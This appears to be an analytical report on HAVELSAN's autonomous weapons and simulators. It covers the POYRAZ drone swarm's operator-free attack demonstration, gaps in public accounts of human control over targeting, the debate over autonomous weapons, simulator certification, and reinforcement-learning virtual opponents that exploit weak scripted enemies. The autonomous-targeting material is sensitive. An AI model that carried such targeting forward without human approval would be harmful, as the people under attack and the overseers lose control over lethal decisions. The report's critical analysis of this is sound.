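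The closest thing to a shared task involved USV-12, an unmanned vessel that HAVELSAN developed with VN Deniz Teknolojileri. ASİSGUARD's SAGAN drone took off autonomously from the vessel and released a training munition without explosives at a mock target on the coast. HAVELSAN did not disclose who chose the target or whether the vessel's sensors had found it.

SANCAR, the armed unmanned vessel, carried out reconnaissance and reported targets to the naval picture. HAVELSAN says the vessel worked with ADVENT as if it were part of the mother ship. HAVELSAN does not specify in its statement what the ship's crew did with the reports.

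A few people cannot closely watch more than 30 live videos, so software that picks out the important pictures is attractive. If HAVELSAN adds such software, the operators will depend on its selection, as ADVENT-AI's users already would.

### The POYRAZ attack demonstration

In a field demonstration that HAVELSAN announced on 30 January 2026, a swarm of its POYRAZ quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) flew to targets, kept formation and attacked without operator intervention. The larger BULUT surveillance drone sent live pictures, and the swarm processed target data from surveillance drones and other sensors. The swarm split into groups, and each group dived at a different target in a coordinated attack. According to HAVELSAN (2026), the drones activated their munitions only when "predefined mission rules and safety conditions" were met.

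The company also simulated interruptions and losses in the communication links, and the swarm continued its mission. When individual drones malfunctioned, they left the group and the others carried on, as one would want from distributed control. A person still started the process. Nacar, the general manager, said that a single operator could give the swarm its task from one control station, after which it could carry out the mission "in a fully autonomous manner".

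Army Recognition's *Türkiye Deploys Autonomous POYRAZ Drone Swarm as Havelsan Demonstrates Live Kamikaze Attacks* treats the demonstration as a significant step, but cautions that resistance to jamming will depend on radio conditions, the strength of the links and how well the drones operate on their own. A simulated loss of the link is a fairly easy test, because the company chooses when it fails and for how long. An enemy could keep jamming until the drones run out of power.

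HAVELSAN did not disclose the number of drones, targets or hits, describe the rules, or say whether the munitions contained live explosives. Two other omissions matter more for human control. The company wrote that the groups were "assigned to different targets", but did not say whether a person had approved those targets or software had selected them from the sensor data. It also did not explain whether the operator could call off the attack once it had begun, or what would happen to such an order if communications were lost.

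Other Turkish demonstrations have kept a person more directly involved in the decision to attack. STM, another Turkish defence company, tested a swarm of its KARGU drones with live warheads. These drones also flew to the area and split into groups by themselves, but they attacked three targets only after a single operator gave the command.

HAVELSAN did something similar with USV-12 and SAGAN in a field demonstration in October 2026. The drone dropped a 60 mm mortar round on a target, and the target was engaged "under operator control", according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İnsansız hava ve deniz araçları "ortak akılda" buluştu*. So HAVELSAN does not apply one rule about operators to all its weapons, or at least does not describe them in the same way.

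### BARKAN 3's firing authority

The most direct public statement about BARKAN 3 is an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, according to which the vehicle currently has no "autonomous firing authority". This is weak evidence because the OECD labels the text as AI-generated from press articles and warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view.

In its press release, HAVELSAN says it designed BARKAN 3 "to work with personnel, not replace them" and calls it a mission assistant, but does not say who fires the weapon. A vehicle could work with soldiers and still choose its own targets.

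A person most likely fires every shot today, because the BARKAN weapons described in these reports are remote-controlled. Azman reports that BARKAN 3 can carry a full-size 12.7 mm remote-controlled weapon station, a type that an operator normally aims through a camera and fires from a console. At the Ateş Serbest exercise in October 2026, a BARKAN fired a remotely commanded weapon of the same calibre. HAVELSAN described the first BARKAN's weapon as remote-controlled as early as 2021, according to Daily Sabah.

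This could change without a new gun, because a remote weapon station takes electronic commands and software can in principle send the same ones as a console. In October 2026 Nacar said that HAVELSAN had further improved BARKAN 3's autonomy, but he did not name the functions in Balaban's report. He may well have meant driving, which the engineers were still tuning in May. A buyer who wants a person to approve every shot should write that requirement into the contract and test it, since the public descriptions do not guarantee it.

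### Whether rules set in advance give people control

According to HAVELSAN's statement about POYRAZ, people set the rules beforehand and the drones attacked only when the rules allowed it. The company describes the rules as a safety measure and the absence of operator intervention as an achievement. It does not say that people therefore controlled the use of force, though its statement could be read that way. HAVELSAN's ADVENT-AI announcement promises that AI supports the operator, but the company does not extend that promise to POYRAZ.

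HAVELSAN's account supports the premise that people set the rules, but it matters whether a commander writes them for one mission or an engineer writes them months earlier. Unlike the engineer, the commander knows the area and the purpose of the attack. If the engineer writes the rules, the commander may have approved them without understanding them in detail.

The premise that the drones attacked only when the rules allowed it is harder to establish. A rule might permit attacks only on armoured vehicles, but the software has to identify those vehicles from a camera image. If it mistakes a tractor for one, the drone will attack a target that the rule was meant to exclude. HAVELSAN has not published how often POYRAZ's software recognises objects correctly.

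Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the rules cover everything that would have changed the commander's mind, or that someone can still intervene if they do not. Suppose a commander orders an attack on a truck, and a group of civilians reaches it a minute later. If the rules mention only the truck and its location, they still permit the attack. A person watching the video could stop it, but only if the link works and the drones accept the order. Because the swarm continues when it loses communications, this safeguard may be missing when it is needed. The designers could have the drones abandon the attack when the link fails, but an enemy could then defeat the swarm by jamming the link.

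Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that armies have long used missiles that steer themselves to a target after launch. The person who fires one often cannot call it back, yet most people would say they decided to use force. Commanders can also limit an autonomous weapon to a small area and a short time, so that the situation has little chance to change. Quadcopters suit this approach because their batteries limit how far and how long they can fly.

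These are good replies if a person picked each target shortly before the attack. POYRAZ would then resemble a group of homing missiles that divide a list of targets among themselves. The replies are much less convincing if software picked the targets from the sensor data, because the person who fires a homing missile has normally chosen what to attack. A time limit leaves less time for further mistakes but does not correct a mistaken identification. HAVELSAN has not disclosed who approved the targets, so its account shows that people limited the use of force in the demonstration, but not that they controlled each attack.

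In Haberler's *Yapay zeka destekli hedef belirlemede savaş suçu sorumluluğu insanlarda kalıyor* (2026), the experts Thomas Weigend and Renato Wolf place legal responsibility for AI-supported targeting with states and commanders, because an AI system cannot bear criminal responsibility. They also warn that a gap in responsibility could let crimes go unpunished. The law may hold a commander responsible for launching a swarm even if the commander could not stop it and nobody controlled the attack at the time.

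Campaigners want a person to oversee the attack itself. Peter Asaro, who chairs the Stop Killer Robots campaign, spoke about the dangers of weapons without human oversight in EtikHaber's *Yapay zeka destekli otonom silahlar insan denetimi olmadan trajik sonuçlara neden olabiliyor* (2026). He gave the example of the attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which he discussed alongside the US military's target lists. Such lists are a form of advice, so the example is relevant to systems like ADVENT-AI as well as to autonomous drones.

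### Turkey's position at the United Nations

Turkey abstained in December 2023 when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution stressed the urgent need to address the concerns these weapons raise and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states, but it did not ban anything. Turkey may have opposed new rules, or only preferred to negotiate them in another forum. The Assembly has since voted on the subject again, so the 2023 vote is not a reliable guide to Turkey's position in 2026.

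Turkey has an industrial interest in the wording of any treaty, since its state institutions own, fund and buy from companies that make these weapons. If a treaty required an operator's command before each attack, STM's swarm could comply as demonstrated. HAVELSAN might have to add such a step to POYRAZ, and would have to decide what the drones do when the command cannot reach them.

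## Simulators and virtual opponents that learn

HAVELSAN's simulation business, one of the main parts of digital troops, includes two kinds of product. The flight simulators each reproduce one type of aircraft, so pilots can learn to fly it without leaving the ground. A separate product, FIVE, simulates the battle around the aircraft, including enemy fighters, missile sites and ships. Pilots training for combat need both. Aviation regulators check flight simulators against the real aircraft, but don't check whether virtual enemies fight like real ones.

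### Full flight simulators and their certification

A full flight simulator combines a replica cockpit, a picture of the outside world and a moving platform. GÖKSİM, HAVELSAN's simulator for the Turkish GÖKBEY helicopter, stands on six legs that can shift the cabin in three directions and rotate it about three axes. When the pilot moves the controls, software calculates how the helicopter would respond and updates the instruments, the picture and the cabin's position together. The legs are too short to keep accelerating the cabin, so simulators of this type usually give a brief push and then tilt slowly, letting gravity press the pilot into the seat.

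HAVELSAN had completed GÖKSİM by March 2026, according to AFM's *Türkiye's HAVELSAN Completes GÖKSİM Full Flight Simulator for GÖKBEY Helicopter* (2026). Nacar, the general manager, said the company had written all the software itself, including the visual system and the airport databases. He also said pilots could practise hundreds of emergencies in the simulator, including engine failure, a cockpit fire and a broken rotor, as Yüzde 100 Yerli's *GÖKSİM to Train GÖKBEY Pilots* reported.

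To certify a simulator, a regulator compares it with the aircraft. The manufacturer needs measurements from real flights, such as how the aircraft climbs after an engine fails. Engineers repeat the manoeuvre in the simulator, and the differences must stay within set tolerances. Pilots also fly the simulator to judge things that are hard to measure. Level D, the highest grade for a full flight simulator, includes checks of sound and vibration. An experienced airline pilot can do nearly all the training for a new aircraft type in a Level D simulator before flying the real aircraft with passengers.

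In December 2025 HAVELSAN announced that an Airbus A320 simulator it had built for Turkish Airlines had received Level D certification from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. According to ASDNews' *HAVELSAN Receives EASA Certification for Turkish Airlines' A320 FFS* (2025), the simulator can represent three engine options across the older and newer versions of the A320. It was the first Level D device with STARVIEW, HAVELSAN's own collimated display. A collimated display uses a curved mirror to make light rays nearly parallel, so a runway on the screen looks far away and both pilots see it in the right direction.

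By June 2026 Turkish Airlines had six HAVELSAN devices with Level D certificates, and a Boeing 737 MAX simulator had just passed its acceptance test at the airline's site, according to AFM's *HAVELSAN Announces Successful Delivery and Site Acceptance Test Completion* (2026). A month later the airline ordered eight more full flight simulators and four flight training devices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Airlines signs contract for 12 flight simulators from HAVELSAN*. The order includes HAVELSAN's first simulators for wide-body aircraft. A flight training device reproduces an aircraft type's cockpit, systems and flight behaviour but usually has no motion platform. Army Recognition's *Türkiye approves first Boeing 737NG pilot training simulator built by Havelsan* (2026) describes one that HAVELSAN built for the Boeing 737NG.

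The certificates are some of the strongest evidence for any HAVELSAN product, because an outside body tested the devices against a published standard. GÖKSİM does not yet have this evidence. AFM and Yüzde 100 Yerli both report that hours in the simulator will count towards pilots' flight time, but neither names a certificate for it. The helicopter has a type certificate from the Turkish civil aviation authority, after 186 tests and about 18,000 flight test points, according to HeliOps' *HAVELSAN completes first FFS for T625 GÖKBEY*. That certificate covers only the helicopter's design. The flight tests may have produced measurements that HAVELSAN can use to qualify the simulator, but someone still has to compare the simulator's behaviour with them.

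### HÜRJET, Spain and the new plant

HAVELSAN built an engineering simulator for the jet trainer HÜRJET while the Turkish company TUSAŞ (Turkish Aerospace) was still developing the aircraft, and engineers used it to test the aerodynamic models and the cockpit, according to Yüzde 100 Yerli's *HÜRJET Simulator Bound for Spain*. HAVELSAN is now doing the same for the fighter KAAN. Manufacturers normally model a simulator on a finished aircraft, but building one earlier can expose a badly placed switch or an awkward response to the controls while changes are still cheap. Because an early simulator is based on predictions, engineers have to correct it once the aircraft flies.

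Spain is buying 30 HÜRJETs, but HAVELSAN will not ship complete simulators there. Nacar said HAVELSAN could now supply "simulator software and all data packages" to the company that builds the Spanish simulators, as AFM's *HAVELSAN to Export HÜRJET Simulator to Spain* reported. Airbus (2026), which leads the Spanish programme, names the Spanish firm Indra as its simulator partner in its announcement and does not mention HAVELSAN. The accounts are compatible, since Indra could build the devices around Turkish flight models, but only the Turkish side has publicly described HAVELSAN's share.

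That share may also shrink. Airbus will fit Spanish avionics to the aircraft and update the simulators to match, with deliveries of the Spanish version between 2031 and 2035. The jet's handling should change little, so HAVELSAN's flight model could carry over more easily than its simulation of the cockpit systems. The training centre at Talavera la Real will have two mission simulators and virtual-reality devices, according to ASDNews' *Airbus to Lead Spain's New Combat Training System* (2025). That report gave 2028 as the date for the ground-based training system, but Airbus now expects it to enter operation in the 2029–2030 academic year.

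HAVELSAN planned to have the HÜRJET simulator ready for the Turkish Air Force in the last quarter of 2026 and does not appear to have announced its delivery yet.

The company is preparing to build far more simulators. President Erdoğan attended the groundbreaking for a new plant near Ankara on 24 February 2026 (Daily Sabah, *Erdoğan's 2 visits, 22 years apart, frame Türkiye's defense journey*, 2026). Halldale's *New Simulator Facility Expands Regional Production Capacity* (2026) gives its size as 17,000 square metres and its capacity as more than 30 simulators a year, with up to 16 in progress at once. To reach that rate, each simulator could spend only about six months in the building. SDArabia's *HAVELSAN SANCAR AUSV Commissioning, Groundbreaking and Facility Inauguration Ceremonies Held* gives the size as 60,000 square metres and the staff as about 600, so the 17,000 square metres may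 cover only the building and the 60,000 the whole site.

Thirty simulators a year would be a big increase for the company. Nacar said at a technology festival in September 2026 that it had developed a little over 400 in its history, according to Anadolu Ajansı. The Turkish Airlines order would fill less than half of one year's capacity.

### FIVE and its scripted forces

HÜRJET also has an onboard simulator. During a real flight, the pilot can practise against virtual enemies shown on the cockpit displays while feeling the forces of a turn. As with any combat simulator on the ground, someone has to decide how those enemies behave.

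FIVE (Forces in Virtual Environment) is HAVELSAN's software for this job, though no public source confirms that HÜRJET uses it. Quantum3D's undated product page, *FIVE*, describes how an instructor uses the software. The instructor first builds the models, choosing for instance the radar, missiles and jammers of an enemy aircraft, and then sets the terrain, the weather, and each force's position and tactics. During the exercise, every simulated aircraft, ship or vehicle repeatedly senses its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out. The instructor can take over at any point, changing an aircraft's height or target or flying it with a joystick, and can replay the whole exercise afterwards.

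These simulated units are computer-generated forces, which are controlled by software rather than by trainees. In FIVE, they follow rules. A rule might make an enemy fighter turn away whenever a missile comes within 10 km. Such a rule is quick to write, but it fails if the fighter is already flying away, is too low to turn or has a wingman to protect. Each exception needs another rule, which can conflict with the existing ones.

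Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, explain why virtual opponents take so much work to build. Developers have to find out what experienced pilots know, turn it into a model of behaviour, and program the model. Knowledge can be lost at each step. The resulting opponents act predictably, so instructors control much of their behaviour by hand. A trainee who learns that the enemy always turns at 10 km may also learn to beat the script, which is poor preparation for a human opponent.

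Gorton and colleagues cite a study by Källström and others that asked 25 pilots what they wanted from simulated forces. The pilots considered deterministic behaviour, meaning the same response every time, essential for basic training. They wanted challenging opponents only for the more advanced stages.

### How FIVE-ML learned

With FIVE-ML, HAVELSAN tried to replace some of the rules with learned behaviour. The company's engineers described the work and their results in a paper for NATO in about 2021.

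They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. Its policy, the rule for choosing actions, is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward now worth more than the same reward later. The agent learns how to attack without instructions, by finding out which sequences of actions tend to earn rewards.

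The engineers trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in one update. Without that limit, an agent that happened to score after firing at an absurd range could start firing at that range every time. PPO divides an action's new probability by its old one and removes the incentive to move this ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, raising an action's probability from 50% brings no further benefit in that update beyond 60%.

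The paper also separates manoeuvres, such as turning onto a heading or holding a height, from tactical choices, such as which enemy to approach and when to attack. Without this separation, an agent would have to discover tactics by moving the controls at random, and would spend much of its training learning to stay in the air. Many researchers divide the problem this way. Gorton and colleagues recommend such hierarchies, in which a high-level policy picks a subtask and a lower-level one carries it out.

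An agent earned 200 points for each enemy destroyed, so one agent facing three enemies could earn 600 at most. Two agents working together could earn 1,000. Both received 200 points for each of the first two kills, which makes 800, but only one of them received the 200 for the last. (Probably the exercise ended with that kill, before the other agent could collect.)

| Training run | Steps | Score | Maximum | Points missing |
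|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-to-ground | 140,000 | 513 | 600 | 87 |
| Air-to-air, two agents | 700,000 | 913 | 1,000 | 87 |
| Begun by imitating the scripted rules | 400,000 | 590 | 600 | 10 |

The two agents in the air-to-air run scored 91% of the maximum and the single agent attacking ground targets scored 86%, but both runs fell 87 points short. If the scores are averages and only kills earned points, failing to destroy the last enemy in about 44% of attempts would explain either result. The air-to-air run took five times as many steps, which is unsurprising because each agent had to adapt to a partner whose behaviour was also changing during training.

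The run that ended at 590 began with imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy a demonstrator. In its simplest form, imitation learning gives the program many pairs of situations and actions, from which it learns to predict what the demonstrator would do. A small mistake can take the agent into a situation that no demonstration covered, where it makes a bigger one. Reinforcement learning can then correct such errors, and starting from imitation lets the agent skip the early stage of nearly random behaviour.

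In this case, FIVE's own scripted rules provided the demonstrations. By the same calculation as before, the trained agent missed the last enemy in only about one in twenty attempts. The result suggests that scripts are a good starting point, but it weakens the argument that learning saves the work of writing them, since these rules had to be written first. It also does not show that imitation made learning faster, because the run took almost three times as many steps as the air-to-ground run and the two may not have been equally difficult.

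### Whether learned behaviour is better

The FIVE-ML results support the claim that an agent can learn to defeat FIVE's scripted forces in set scenarios, but they are not enough to show that learned behaviour beats scripted behaviour in general.

The enemies' scripts gave them no defence against infrared missiles. These missiles home in on heat, and an aircraft under attack would normally release flares to draw them away. An agent facing enemies that never do so can score highly by getting into range and firing. FIVE's product page lists flares among the countermeasures the software can model, so HAVELSAN could presumably have set a harder test, at least with the current version.

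The reinforcement-learning runs also used fixed starting positions. An agent that always begins in the same place may learn one good route to the enemy and fail if the fight starts 20 km further north. Most studies in the 2024 survey varied the starting positions or speeds for this reason. Gorton and colleagues point out that this is still not enough for a training system, because developers cannot predict every situation an instructor might create.

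A high score is also the wrong measure if the purpose is training. The agent received rewards for kills, not for following the doctrine of any real air force. It might win with a tactic that no human pilot would try, and trainees who practised against it would then be preparing for an unrealistic opponent. The paper does not report a test with trainee pilots, so its results cannot show whether anyone learned more from the new opponents than from the old ones. A useful trial would train one group against each type of opponent and then have both groups fly against the same experienced pilot.

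With a neural network, instructors would also lose the ability to read a rule, explain it to a trainee in the debriefing and change it before the next exercise. The reasons for the network's choices are implicit in its many weights, and making it slightly less aggressive may require retraining unless the designers built in a way to adjust it.

Other groups had already shown that the method could produce capable agents. In 2020, in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a learned agent beat an expert human pilot in simulated dogfights, and an agent from the programme later flew a modified F-16. These were close-range duels, but real air combat now mostly takes place at distances where the pilots cannot see each other. Fewer than half of the studies in the survey covered such fights. Gorton and colleagues concluded that the field still had far to go before learned agents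 improved pilot training.

FIVE-ML probably never reached a customer. HAVELSAN does not appear to have published another paper on it or announced a simulator that contains it. The FIVE product page offers only rule-based behaviour, but it is undated and may be older than the project. FIVE-ML is also missing from the 24 groups of studies in the 2024 survey, though the survey covers literature chosen by judgement and could have missed it. HAVELSAN may have continued the work without publicity, as military customers often prefer.

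### Simulation in BARKAN's development

HAVELSAN also uses simulation to develop the BARKAN ground vehicle. When it announced mass production in May 2025, the company said that virtual and field tests had made BARKAN the most powerful and best-equipped vehicle in its class, according to Mönch's *BARKAN, the first mass-produced Unmanned Ground Vehicle in its class*. The company did not name the software, describe a test or give a result. Simulation can help engineers find faults in the driving software and choose between designs, but it cannot make a vehicle well equipped.

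Engineers usually connect the vehicle's real software to a virtual vehicle. The simulator generates what the cameras and lidar would detect, the software responds with steering commands, and the simulator calculates where the vehicle goes. Engineers can then cut the radio link at the worst moment while jamming satellite navigation, and repeat the test a thousand times with small changes, without risking a vehicle. Simulation saves even more when testing swarms, because a field trial of a thirty-vehicle swarm requires thirty real vehicles.

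A simulation of BARKAN is only as good as its model of the terrain. Mud, dust on a lens and tall grass that looks solid to lidar are difficult to model, and software that works on clean simulated terrain may stop in front of a harmless bush in the field. Engineers therefore drive the same route in the simulator and in the field and compare the results, much as a regulator compares a flight simulator with the aircraft. HAVELSAN has the experience to do this well, but it has not published such a comparison for BARKAN.
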